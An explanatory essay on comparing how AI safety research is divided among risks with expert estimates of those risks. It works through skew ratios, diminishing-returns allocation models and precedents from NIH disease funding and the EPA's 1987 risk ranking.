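# Judging AI safety research priorities against expert estimates of risk

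## What is being compared, and why

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of these harms already happen, such as discrimination and fraud. Others are catastrophes that have not happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design, or the loss of human control over highly capable AI. Researchers and funders cannot give all of these risks equal attention, and work on one leaves fewer people to study the others. One way to judge their choices is to compare the share of research on each risk with the probability and severity that experts assign to it. If experts rate a risk as large and hardly anyone works on it, it seems neglected.

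### What counts as AI safety research

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts AI safety research into three kinds. The first involves no experiments and includes lists of possible harms, arguments about how advanced systems might come to pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and proposals for regulation. The second is work to understand existing systems. Evaluators test what a model can do and how readily it produces harmful output, red teams attack it as a malicious user would, and interpretability researchers trace the computations inside it to explain its behavior. The third is work to make systems less harmful, for example by filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models on human judgments of their answers, or finding ways for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than they are.

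People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor a broad definition that includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with it if asked, but argue that these researchers often speak and act as if the field covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. Work on bias, misinformation or privacy is then treated as marginal or as part of a different subject, usually called AI ethics. The definition affects who counts as an expert, how the field sets its priorities, and how those priorities can be measured. If it excludes research on bias, for example, the field will appear to do none.

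### Why people suspect a skew

Some of the suspicion is about the community that built the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its origins to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about threats to humanity's survival. It also describes a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats reducing such threats as a long-term moral priority. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarized in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found a close-knit community with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and outsized influence on policy. People who read the same forums and know the same colleagues may come to agree on which problems matter whether or not they are right. The ethnography is evidence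 about how such agreement forms, but it doesn't show whether the agreed priorities are mistaken.

Commercial and academic incentives give a different reason for suspicion. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on the cognitive and mental health effects of AI assistants, such as addiction and the loss of skills that people stop practicing. They found 10 articles among about 18,000 in 2025. They suggest five causes:

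- Companies attend first to risks that the law already covers.
- Companies also favor work that makes customers trust and feel comfortable with a product.
- Some harms, such as a violent image, are easier to identify than a slow decline in critical thinking.
- Researchers under pressure to publish pick problems on which they can expect quick progress.
- Academics follow the agenda of an industry that has most of the money, computing power and talent.

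Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that this list relies heavily on their own perception. But none of the five causes depends on anyone's beliefs about extinction, so they could skew a field even if effective altruism had never influenced it.

A third criticism is about whose suffering counts. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract. Silva concludes that whether a harm is treated as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than on how severe the harm is. The definitions used for sorting class most research on social bias as ethics, so they create some of this separation themselves. Silva acknowledges this and so also checks the vocabulary of each abstract, which the sorting does not determine. Of 254 papers focused on race,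 only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

The same count gives some reason to doubt that the field is preoccupied with catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI systems, or methods for controlling systems that might be working against their users. The 1.3% can leave out relevant work, because most of Silva's categories are techniques and each paper went into just one of them. For example, a paper classed as interpretability falls outside the 1.3% even if its purpose is to help catch deceptive models. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's publications, also found a wide range of topics and disputes the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

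So one critic can describe the field as fixated on extinction while another points out that few papers mention extinction or anything like it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce attention and funding. They had a language model score about 3,500 papers from the two fields, and 95.4% did not substantively engage with the other field. If the two sides rarely debate each other in print, a common standard would help, and estimates of risk are an obvious candidate.

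### The comparison in four steps

1. **Choose a risk taxonomy**, meaning the list of categories into which both the risks and the research will go. The categories have to be risks. A list of techniques, like most of Silva's, will not do, because nobody can ask an expert how probable interpretability is.
2. **Measure each risk's research share**, the fraction of the field's papers, people or money that goes to it. These can differ a good deal, since one expensive project may yield a single paper.
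3. **Obtain expert estimates** of how probable each risk is and how severe the harm would be. Researchers call a structured procedure for doing this *expert elicitation*, and they use it where past data are scarce. The questions need a fixed period and a stated threshold of harm, or the answers will not be comparable.
4. **Compute the benchmark share and the skew ratio.** The benchmark share is the fraction of research that a risk would receive if the field divided its work in proportion to the chosen measure of risk. The skew ratio is the research share divided by the benchmark share. A ratio above 1 means more work than the benchmark implies, and a ratio below 1 means less.

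The usual measure of risk is *expected harm*, which is probability multiplied by severity:

expected harm = probability × severity

benchmark share = expected harm of one risk ÷ total expected harm of all the risks in the taxonomy

skew ratio = research share ÷ benchmark share

When a risk could turn out mild or terrible, its expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its severity. A 10% chance of losing $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $500 billion add up to an expected loss of $6 billion, of which $5 billion comes from the less likely outcome. Severity has to be measured as an amount, such as deaths or dollars. A score of 4 on a five-point scale does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 2, so multiplying such scores by probabilities gives a number with no clear meaning.

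In an invented example, a field publishes 100 papers on three risks, and experts estimate how likely each risk is to occur in the next five years and how much damage it would do.

| Risk | Probability | Damage | Expected harm | Benchmark share | Research share | Skew ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| B | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
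| C | 1% | $250 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |

Researchers do three times as much work on Risk A as the benchmark implies, even though it is by far the most likely to happen. They do too little on Risk C, which will probably never happen.

If the experts put the probability of C at 2% instead of 1%, its expected harm doubles to $5 billion and the total rises to $7.5 billion. The ratio for C falls to 0.45, but the ratio for B also rises from 1.0 to 1.5, even though nobody has changed their estimate for B or written another paper on it. Because the shares must add up to 100%, uncertainty in the estimate for one large risk affects the ratios for all the others. A disagreement between 1% and 2% would be small for forecasts of rare events.

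The ratios also depend on the taxonomy. Merging A and B gives one category with a research share of 70% and a benchmark share of 50%. Its ratio of 1.4 hides the threefold excess on A.

The same arithmetic can be done with measures other than expected harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that researchers describe with harms recorded in a database of real incidents. Malicious uses of AI made up 17% of the risks in research and over 22% of the recorded harms, and dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio a little under 0.8. Privacy and security made up 12% of the risks in research and 8% of the harms, a ratio of 1.5. A simple count of incidents gives a minor fraud the same weight as a fatal accident. An incident database also covers only what has already happened, so the comparison has to rely on somebody's judgment for harms without a track record.

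### Absolute and conditional probabilities

Surveys ask experts for two kinds of probability, and confusing them can ruin the comparison. An *absolute* probability is the chance that something happens within a given period: "How likely is it that an AI system causes a catastrophe by 2100?" A *conditional* probability assumes that some other event has occurred: "If AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100, how likely is it that the cause was an AI system pursuing goals of its own?" If an expert answers 10% to the first question and 50% to the second, multiplying them gives a 5% absolute probability of a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals.

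A second expert might give the same conditional estimate of 50% but put the chance of any catastrophe at 0.1%. The absolute probability would then be 0.05%, a hundred times lower than the first expert's. Anyone who saw only the conditional estimates would think the two experts agreed.

Conditional probabilities can serve as the benchmark shares for research on catastrophes if the possible causes do not overlap, cover every case and would all be equally severe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then a factor in each risk's expected harm, so it cancels out of the shares, and both experts would give half of all research on catastrophes to the same scenario. But conditional probabilities don't determine how much work should go to catastrophes rather than to fraud or discrimination. The two experts would disagree sharply about that question, which is the one that divides safety from ethics.

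One problem with absolute probabilities is that risk categories can overlap. A weapon designed with the help of AI may belong under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities." The probabilities can then add up to more than 100%, and a single event can add to the benchmark shares of two categories.

### Where the idea of proportional effort comes from

The benchmark is based on the principle that, because time and money are limited, a risk with ten times the expected harm should get ten times the effort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, attributes this principle to ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's risk-management standard. According to the paper, the standard advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then "allocating mitigation effort in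 proportion to expected harm."

ISO's *Risk management* (2018) contains no rule that effort should be proportional to expected harm. The word "proportionate" appears in a principle about fitting the risk-management process to an organization's own circumstances and objectives. Under the guidance on particular risks, an organization compares its analysis of each risk with its own criteria, and one acceptable result is to do nothing further. If it decides to act, it weighs the benefits of each option against the costs and effort, and its plan should then give the order in which it will carry out the measures. An organization could follow all of this and spend most of its budget on a middling risk because that risk had an affordable remedy and the larger ones did not. ISO's web page for the standard lists better allocation of resources among the benefits, but it also gives no formula. ISO confirmed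 this edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

Saeri and colleagues also cite the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which comes closer. *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and advises organizations to prioritize resources by the assessed level of risk. This supports putting the largest risks first, but it doesn't imply that a risk twice as large should get twice the staff. NIST also says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage them, regardless of how resources are divided.

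The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses risk limits. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with acceptance criteria they set in advance. Under a rule like this, work on a risk continues until the risk is acceptable, so two risks with equal expected harm could need very different amounts of work.

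All of this guidance is for organizations that manage their own risks, not for a research field dividing its labor. Proportional effort may still be a reasonable target for a field, but it needs a justification other than ISO 31000.

Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether research effort should be proportional to risk at all. If research can quickly reduce a modest risk but barely reduce a huge one, matching effort to size would waste work, so the answer depends on how much an extra year of research would reduce each risk. The second is whether expert estimates can serve as an independent measure. Many of the experts belong to the field whose priorities are in question. They may have chosen their topics because they already thought those risks were large, or they may have come to think so through years of working on them. Either way, their estimates would tend to agree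 with the research they are supposed to check.

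## When research should be proportional to risk

A fixed number of researchers prevents the most harm when each person works on the risk where they would reduce harm the most. Whether this makes effort proportional to risk depends on how the harm from each risk falls as more people work on it.

### Dividing a fixed number of researchers

Let R be the expected harm from a risk, x the number of people studying it, and t its tractability, meaning how much the risk falls for a given amount of added work. Research usually has *diminishing returns*: people take the easiest and most useful projects first, so each new researcher adds less than the one before. A logarithm is a common way to describe this:

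benefit = R × t × log(x)

Under this formula, each doubling of the staff adds the same benefit. Going from 5 people to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 20, although the second step takes twice as many new people.

One extra researcher adds roughly R × t ÷ x, the slope of this curve, which economists call the *marginal return*. If the marginal return is higher for one risk than for another, the field can prevent more harm by moving a researcher to the risk with the higher return. The division of researchers is best when the marginal return is the same for every risk, which happens when x is proportional to R × t. So research should be proportional to risk if returns are logarithmic and all the risks are equally tractable.

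For example, suppose a field has 30 researchers and two equally tractable risks (t = 1) with expected harms of 20 and 10. If 15 people work on each, an extra person adds 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 on the larger risk and 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 on the smaller one. Moving people to the larger risk helps until 20 work on it and 10 work on the smaller one, when an extra person adds 1 on either.

The answer changes if returns diminish more slowly. Another common formula raises x to a power a between 0 and 1:

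benefit = R × t × x^a

An extra researcher now adds a × R × t ÷ x^(1−a). Setting this equal across the risks makes x proportional to (R × t)^(1/(1−a)). With square-root returns (a = 1/2), the exponent is 2, so a risk with twice the expected harm should get four times as many researchers. The field should therefore divide its 30 people into 24 and 6.

Lichtenberg (2001) derived the same rule for medicine in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*. In his model, policymakers want to cure as many people as possible, and the chance of finding a cure rises with a power of the money spent. A disease with twice as many patients should then get more than twice the money, because a cure would help twice as many people and cost no more to find. Spending the same amount per patient on every disease would therefore be inefficient.

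A smaller risk can warrant more researchers than a larger one if it is more tractable. If the smaller risk is three times as tractable, risk times tractability (R × t) is 20 for the larger risk and 30 for the smaller one. With logarithmic returns, most of the researchers should then work on the smaller risk.

| Assumptions | Researchers on the larger risk | Researchers on the smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
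| Logarithmic returns, equal tractability | 20 | 10 |
| Square-root returns, equal tractability | 24 | 6 |
| Logarithmic returns, smaller risk three times as tractable | 12 | 18 |

### How quickly returns diminish

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns, in *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), concerns problems that need to be solved only once, when nobody knows even roughly how much work that will take. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 person-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to include the amount needed. There is then a one-third chance of success in each step: 10 to 100 person-years, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. Each doubling of total effort within the range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is a logarithmic return.

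Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion essay that the same pattern should appear across the many problems in a research field. If the problems range from very easy to extremely hard, and the harder ones are no more valuable, then each tenfold increase in effort solves about as many problems as the last. The pattern does not hold if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

There is some evidence that returns to research are logarithmic. In an essay on real-world examples, Cotton-Barratt notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this result, but he admits that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain it. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total. The relationship was logarithmic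 in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. As Cotton-Barratt says, the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress. But AI safety is a young field, so if the finding holds, its researchers should concentrate on the largest risks more than proportionality implies.

At least one large funder has used a power formula. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024), the grantmaker Open Philanthropy modeled donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities, with a curve equivalent to a = 0.625. By default, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its own grants as logarithmic. If the GiveWell curve applied to AI safety, a risk with twice the expected harm would deserve about six times as many researchers.

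Some problems fit neither formula. *Most Problems Fall Within a 100x Tractability Range* (Kwa, 2022) gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about as much trash as the last. When returns are constant, all 30 researchers should work on the risk with the highest R × t. A commenter on Kwa's essay points out that early work can also be worth less than later work. Raising total spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because no vaccine could reach billions of people on that budget, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. If two risks both need a minimum amount of work before anything improves, dividing people between them may help with neither.

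### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists developed a similar way of thinking about where to give. GiveWell (2013) announced that it would look for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. It planned to ask what the problem was, what people could do about it, and who else was working on it. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky turned these questions into criteria a year later. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, defined them as follows:

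- *Importance* is how much good a small, medium or large policy victory would do.
- *Tractability* is the prospect of achieving such a victory.
- *Crowdedness* is how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for similar goals. Later writers usually turn this around and call it *neglectedness*.

Karnofsky thought he could sort causes into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant ones, but he had limited confidence even in that and did not offer a formula. He also warned that the criteria depend on one another. Judging how much a large victory would be worth requires some idea of what is possible, and gaps in existing efforts are a reason to expect progress.

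The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours later published a version with numbers. 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, breaks the good done by one extra person into three parts, which *Against Neglectedness* (2017) and Kwa write out as ratios:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

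neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the middle terms cancel. Suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent 20 units of harm, that 10 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 10% of it. Adding one person increases the staff by 10% and solves about 1% of the problem, which prevents 0.2 units of harm.

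In the marginal return R × t ÷ x, R is importance, t is tractability and 1 ÷ x is neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived an equivalent expression from his model in *Estimating Cost-Effectiveness for Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, and says he did not set out to reproduce the framework. The framework identifies where the next person should work. If returns were logarithmic and everyone followed the framework, they would end up dividing their work in proportion to R × t.

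The skew ratio compares x with R and leaves out tractability. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher is proportional to tractability divided by the skew ratio. An extra researcher is therefore more valuable on a risk with a ratio of 0.5 than on a risk with a ratio of 1 only if the first risk is more than half as tractable as the second.

80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, and only a few research institutes work on preventing its causes. But one reason for the neglect is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. Neglect is a good sign only if other people avoid the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit.

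*Against Neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection is strongest where returns don't diminish. For example, the number of people already clearing a pile of trash has little effect on how much one more person can remove. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework* (2022) describes a revision by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that covers such cases by replacing neglectedness with *leverage*, the effect of existing work on the value of additional work. Leverage can be positive, negative or zero.

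### Work by people outside the field

In the formulas, x includes everyone who reduces the risk, whether or not they consider themselves AI safety researchers. Suppose outsiders supply the equivalent of 12 people on the larger risk in the example and none on the smaller one. With the field's own 30 researchers, the total is 42. If returns are logarithmic and tractability is equal, the best division is 28 people on the larger risk and 14 on the smaller one. Outsiders already provide 12 of the 28, so the field should supply 16 people for the larger risk and 14 for the smaller one.

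The field has chosen the best division of researchers available to it here, and moving people to the larger risk would make things worse. Counting only the field's own work would still show a skew. The larger risk gets 53% of the field's researchers against a benchmark share of 67%, a ratio of 0.8, while the smaller risk has a ratio of 1.4.

Outside work is hard to measure because much of it has another purpose. 80,000 Hours says that most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from general biomedical research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) tried to estimate how much general academic research contributes to AI safety. It started from roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and guessed what share of their research would help control very advanced systems. It then counted each unit of that work as 80% less effective than work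 by dedicated safety researchers. Even so, it estimated that the academics' contribution was at least as large as the dedicated researchers', to within an order of magnitude.

That result depends on very rough guesses, and the essay expresses low confidence in its numbers. One commenter thought that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work, which would imply a discount much larger than 80%. The disagreement was about whether people working toward other goals can solve the hardest problems. In the example, 60 outsiders count as 12 people at a discount of 80%, but as only 3 at 95%. With the 95% discount, the field should divide its own researchers into 19 and 11 instead of 16 and 14.

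Outsiders may also react to what the field does, by moving into a subject it has shown to be worthwhile or by leaving one because the field is now working on it. Lichtenberg and Cotton-Barratt both assume that this doesn't happen, to keep their models simple.

The amount of future work on each risk also matters. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a former research group at Oxford, argued that researchers should give extra weight to scenarios in which a solution is needed early, because less work will have been done by then. If people will complete 50 person-years of work on a risk that arrives soon and 200 on one that arrives later, an extra person-year on the early risk is worth four times as much, other things being equal. Expert estimates of each risk's probability and severity don't include how much work will be done on it.

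### When research is what keeps a risk low

Experts who estimate the probability of a disaster normally assume that people will keep trying to prevent it, so they are estimating the risk that remains after that work. If the work is effective, the remaining risk is small, and comparing the amount of research with the estimated risk can make the most successful research look excessive.

Suppose two risks would each have an expected harm of 20 if nobody studied them. The field puts 15 people on each, and their work cuts the first risk to 5 but the second only to 18. Experts who estimate the remaining harm correctly will say 5 and 18, which gives benchmark shares of 22% and 78%. The skew ratio is then 2.3 for the first risk and 0.6 for the second. Following those ratios would move people away from the risk where research reduced expected harm by 15 and toward the one where it reduced it by only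 2.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on how long the results last. If the 15 people found a permanent fix, they have finished most of the job and some of them should move. If they are red teams who must find each new model's weaknesses before criminals do, the harm will rise back toward 20 after they leave. For this kind of work, the field needs an estimate of what would happen if the research stopped. A survey can ask about more than one scenario, as Saeri and colleagues did, but it has to include the one where the research stops.

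Lichtenberg noticed the same problem in medicine, where a disease may impose a heavy burden partly because past research on it was unproductive. A large remaining risk can therefore reflect failed research as well as how much there is to gain, so a benchmark based on the size of remaining risks will tend to favor intractable problems.

### When more research would not help

Some large risks need something other than research. Vaccines for many childhood diseases already exist, for example, and the remaining task is to get them to children. Similarly, if an AI company knows how to test a dangerous model but skips the tests because a competitor is about to release its own, a better test will not solve the problem, but a law that requires testing might. The expected harm could be enormous even though more technical research would do almost nothing to reduce it.

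Harding and Kirk-Giannini count proposals for regulation as safety research, so the research share includes some policy work, but it leaves out most of the work of lobbying for laws, passing them and enforcing them. A risk that governments are best placed to reduce could therefore have a low skew ratio even if society were giving it the right amount of attention.

Research can also be of little use because nobody knows where to start. Kwa cites the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to attack the problem. A commenter on Kwa's essay suggested that AI risk might be similar. He cited Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to control very advanced AI, as saying that MIRI saw no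 promising approach to the core problem. If MIRI is right, estimates of a high extinction risk don't by themselves justify more of the current technical research. They could support policies to delay the most dangerous systems, or exploratory work to find better methods.

### Proportionality as a default

Nobody has reliable figures for t, but researchers still have to choose what to work on. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, faced the same difficulty with US grants to protect cities from attack. They wrote that dividing the money efficiently would depend on how cost-effective each way of reducing risk was, which no one knew how to measure. Until someone could measure it, they recommended dividing the money roughly in proportion to risk, because places at higher risk probably have more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

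The logarithmic formula provides a more general argument. Benefit is proportional to tractability, t, so someone who is unsure about t can use its average value. If they have no reason to expect one risk to be more tractable than another, the averages are equal and the best division of research is proportional to R. They don't have to believe the risks really are equally tractable. Cotton-Barratt also conjectures, without proof, that people who know the benefits of solving several problems but not their difficulty should work on all of them at once, in proportion to the benefits.

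The example with 30 researchers gives an idea of how much is lost when the proportional default is wrong. If returns follow a square root, the proportional split of 20 and 10 prevents as much harm as about 29 researchers divided in the best way. If returns are logarithmic, the proportional split is worth about 26 optimally divided researchers when the smaller risk is three times as tractable, and about 18 when it is ten times as tractable. In this example, ignoring a large difference in tractability loses far more than misjudging the shape of the returns curve.

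Researchers disagree about how much problems differ in tractability. Cotton-Barratt argues that the differences are usually modest for problems that might turn out to be easy. Suppose one problem has a 50% chance of being solved by the time people have done 10 times as much work on it as they have so far, and another has a 50% chance of being solved by the time they have done 10,000 times as much. In his model, the first is only about four times as tractable as the second. Kwa argues that most problems worth considering fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. Both assume roughly logarithmic returns to work, and both make exceptions for problems that may be impossible to solve.

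Willis and colleagues had a better case for proportionality in counterterrorism than there is in AI safety. Cities can use similar measures against terrorism, such as training emergency workers, so it is reasonable to expect more opportunities to reduce risk where the risk is greater. Fraud and loss of control over advanced AI have much less in common. Lichtenberg's point about unproductive research also suggests that the largest remaining risks could be harder than average to reduce.

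A skew ratio of 3 is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, since the risk may be three times as tractable as the average. If the ratios for two risks differ by a factor of 1,000, tractability alone is unlikely to explain the difference, unless one of the problems is close to hopeless or outsiders are already doing most of the work. For differences in between, the comparison needs separate evidence about tractability, such as expert ratings.

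## The same comparison in medicine and environmental protection

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared US medical funding with the harm that diseases cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar comparison for pollution in 1987. The medical researchers had data on deaths and illness, but the EPA had to rely mostly on its experts' judgment, as AI safety researchers do for the gravest risks.

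### Medical research and the burden of disease

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In the mid-1990s, members of Congress began to question how it divided its money among diseases. According to Agnew's *Decisions, Decisions*, Congressman Ernest Istook worried that the diseases costing taxpayers the most might not be getting a proportionate share. Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the process. In 1998 the institute recommended that the NIH give more consideration to the burden of each disease.

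A year later, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH funding for 29 diseases with six measures of burden. Some were simple counts, such as the number of new cases or deaths. The best predictor of funding was the *disability-adjusted life-year* (DALY), which combines early death with illness:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with the disease × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for 20 years with a disease weighted 0.2 and then dies 10 years early loses 4 + 10 = 14 DALYs.

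The choice of measure can change which diseases look most serious. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the study in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011). They list about 1,000 deaths a year from depression in North America and 181,000 from lung cancer. But depression accounted for about 4.6 million DALYs, the most of any condition on their list, and lung cancer for 1.4 million.

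Gross and colleagues found no relationship between a disease's funding and its number of cases, and only a weak one between funding and deaths. Disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), explained 39% of the variance in funding. Some diseases looked overfunded on one measure but not on another, but AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia looked generously funded on every measure.

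Gillum and colleagues compared 2006 funding with 2004 disease burden and found that DALYs explained 33% of the variance in funding, so the match between the two had not improved since the Institute of Medicine's advice. AIDS received $2,474 million more than its burden predicted. Depression received $719 million less, and injuries $691 million less.

A disease's "predicted" funding is the amount expected for its burden based on a line fitted to the NIH's own spending, which is not necessarily the right amount. On this line, a disease with twice the DALYs gets only 37% more money, and one with ten times the DALYs gets less than three times as much. Under a proportional benchmark, the latter would get ten times as much, and under Lichtenberg's model even more. A very burdensome disease can therefore receive its predicted funding and still get much less than a proportional share.

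The skew ratio doesn't have this problem. AIDS received 24% of the money for the 29 conditions and caused 2% of their DALYs, a ratio of about 11. Depression received 3% of the money and caused 17% of the DALYs, a ratio of about 0.17. Tuberculosis has the highest ratio, about 35, although its funding was only $89 million above the fitted line. It causes very little illness in North America, so its benchmark share is tiny and even a modest amount of money produces a large ratio.

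### How the verdict depends on the model

Gillum and colleagues also predicted funding in two other ways. One model adds the revenue of charities devoted to each disease. The other makes funding proportional to DALYs and adjusts for the number and average cost of hospital stays. The table gives actual minus predicted funding for six of the conditions, in millions of dollars.

| Condition | DALYs only | DALYs and charity revenue | Proportional to DALYs, adjusted for hospital use |
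|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | +2,474 | +2,306 | +1,835 |
| Perinatal conditions | +297 | +114 | −194 |
| Dementia | +18 | −159 | −524 |
| Alcohol abuse | −202 | +152 | −152 |
| Asthma | −198 | −235 | +40 |
| Depression | −719 | −689 | −951 |

Perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, received $789 million. The first model predicts $492 million and the third predicts $983 million, so these conditions are overfunded by $297 million under the first and underfunded by $194 million under the third. Eight of the 29 conditions switch between overfunded and underfunded depending on the model. The other 21, including AIDS and depression, stay in the same category under all three models.

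Of the models that Gillum and colleagues report for 2006, the one with charity revenue explains the most variance (41%), but that doesn't make it the best standard. It reduces the shortfall for injuries from $691 million to $123 million, apparently because injuries attract little charity. Low charity revenue may help explain why the NIH spends so little on injuries, but it isn't a good reason to spend less on them.

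### Why later studies disagree

Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, studied 46 diseases and found that DALYs explained 29% of the variance in 2019 funding, a result similar to those of the earlier studies. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found almost no relationship between burden and funding. Across 27 diseases and 13 years of data, their five measures of burden explained an average of 0.4% of the variance. When they left out AIDS, DALYs explained an average of 13%.

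Most of this disagreement probably comes from a choice of scale. Gillum's and Ballreich's teams took logarithms of funding and burden before comparing them, which measures each disease's distance from the line as a multiple. Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages. On that scale, a disease with very high funding and a low burden, such as AIDS, can hide the pattern among the others. In the figures Gillum and colleagues published for 2006, DALYs explain 33% of the variance with logarithms but 0.6% without them. Leaving out AIDS raises the second result to only 8%.

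Ballreich and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.08 between the change in a disease's burden from 2008 to 2019 and the change in its funding. The best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008, which explained 88% of the variance. Once the researchers controlled for 2008 funding, burden was no longer a statistically significant predictor. They suggest that scientists and NIH staff who have spent years on a disease may push to keep its funding where it is.

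Alzheimer's disease and other dementias were an exception to this stability. Their funding rose by 352% while their share of the national burden rose by only 4%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to a deliberate decision by the US government, and say that some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. Part of the apparent growth in Alzheimer's research may therefore have been relabeling. Counts of AI safety papers could be distorted in the same way if funders favor certain words.

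### Scientific opportunity and spillovers

Defenders of the NIH's choices usually appeal to scientific opportunity, a form of tractability, and argue that money should go where researchers are ready to make progress. In 1998 the Institute of Medicine included scientific opportunity among five criteria, along with public health needs, the quality of the research, a diversified portfolio and adequate infrastructure.

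Ballreich and colleagues accept that the NIH looks for the most promising research but doubt that this explains its spending. They argue that the diseases offering the best chances of a breakthrough should change as scientists make discoveries, but the division of money among diseases has barely changed in more than a decade.

A second defense is that research on one disease often helps with others. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV drugs led to similar treatments for hepatitis C, and that HIV research has contributed to knowledge of the immune system and to treatments for cancer and heart disease. Stable funding is not evidence against this argument, because research on a disease could keep adding to knowledge of the immune system for decades. But Carter and Gevorkian don't estimate the total value of these benefits, and without an estimate the argument could justify almost any amount of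 funding.

### Experts rank pollution risks

Environmental officials had no common measure like the DALY. For the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Four groups each ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, explains the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

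The experts started from existing data but had to fill large gaps with their own judgment. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants out of hundreds or thousands. If these 30 were typical, the total risk could be enormous. But the EPA might have studied them first because they were the worst, in which case the rest would add much less. According to Morgenstern, the experts were still confident in their final rankings.

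No problem ranked high on all four types of risk. Global warming, for example, ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for health. The EPA's priorities differed markedly from these rankings and were closer to what the public told pollsters.

| Problem | Experts' ranking of risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
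| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |

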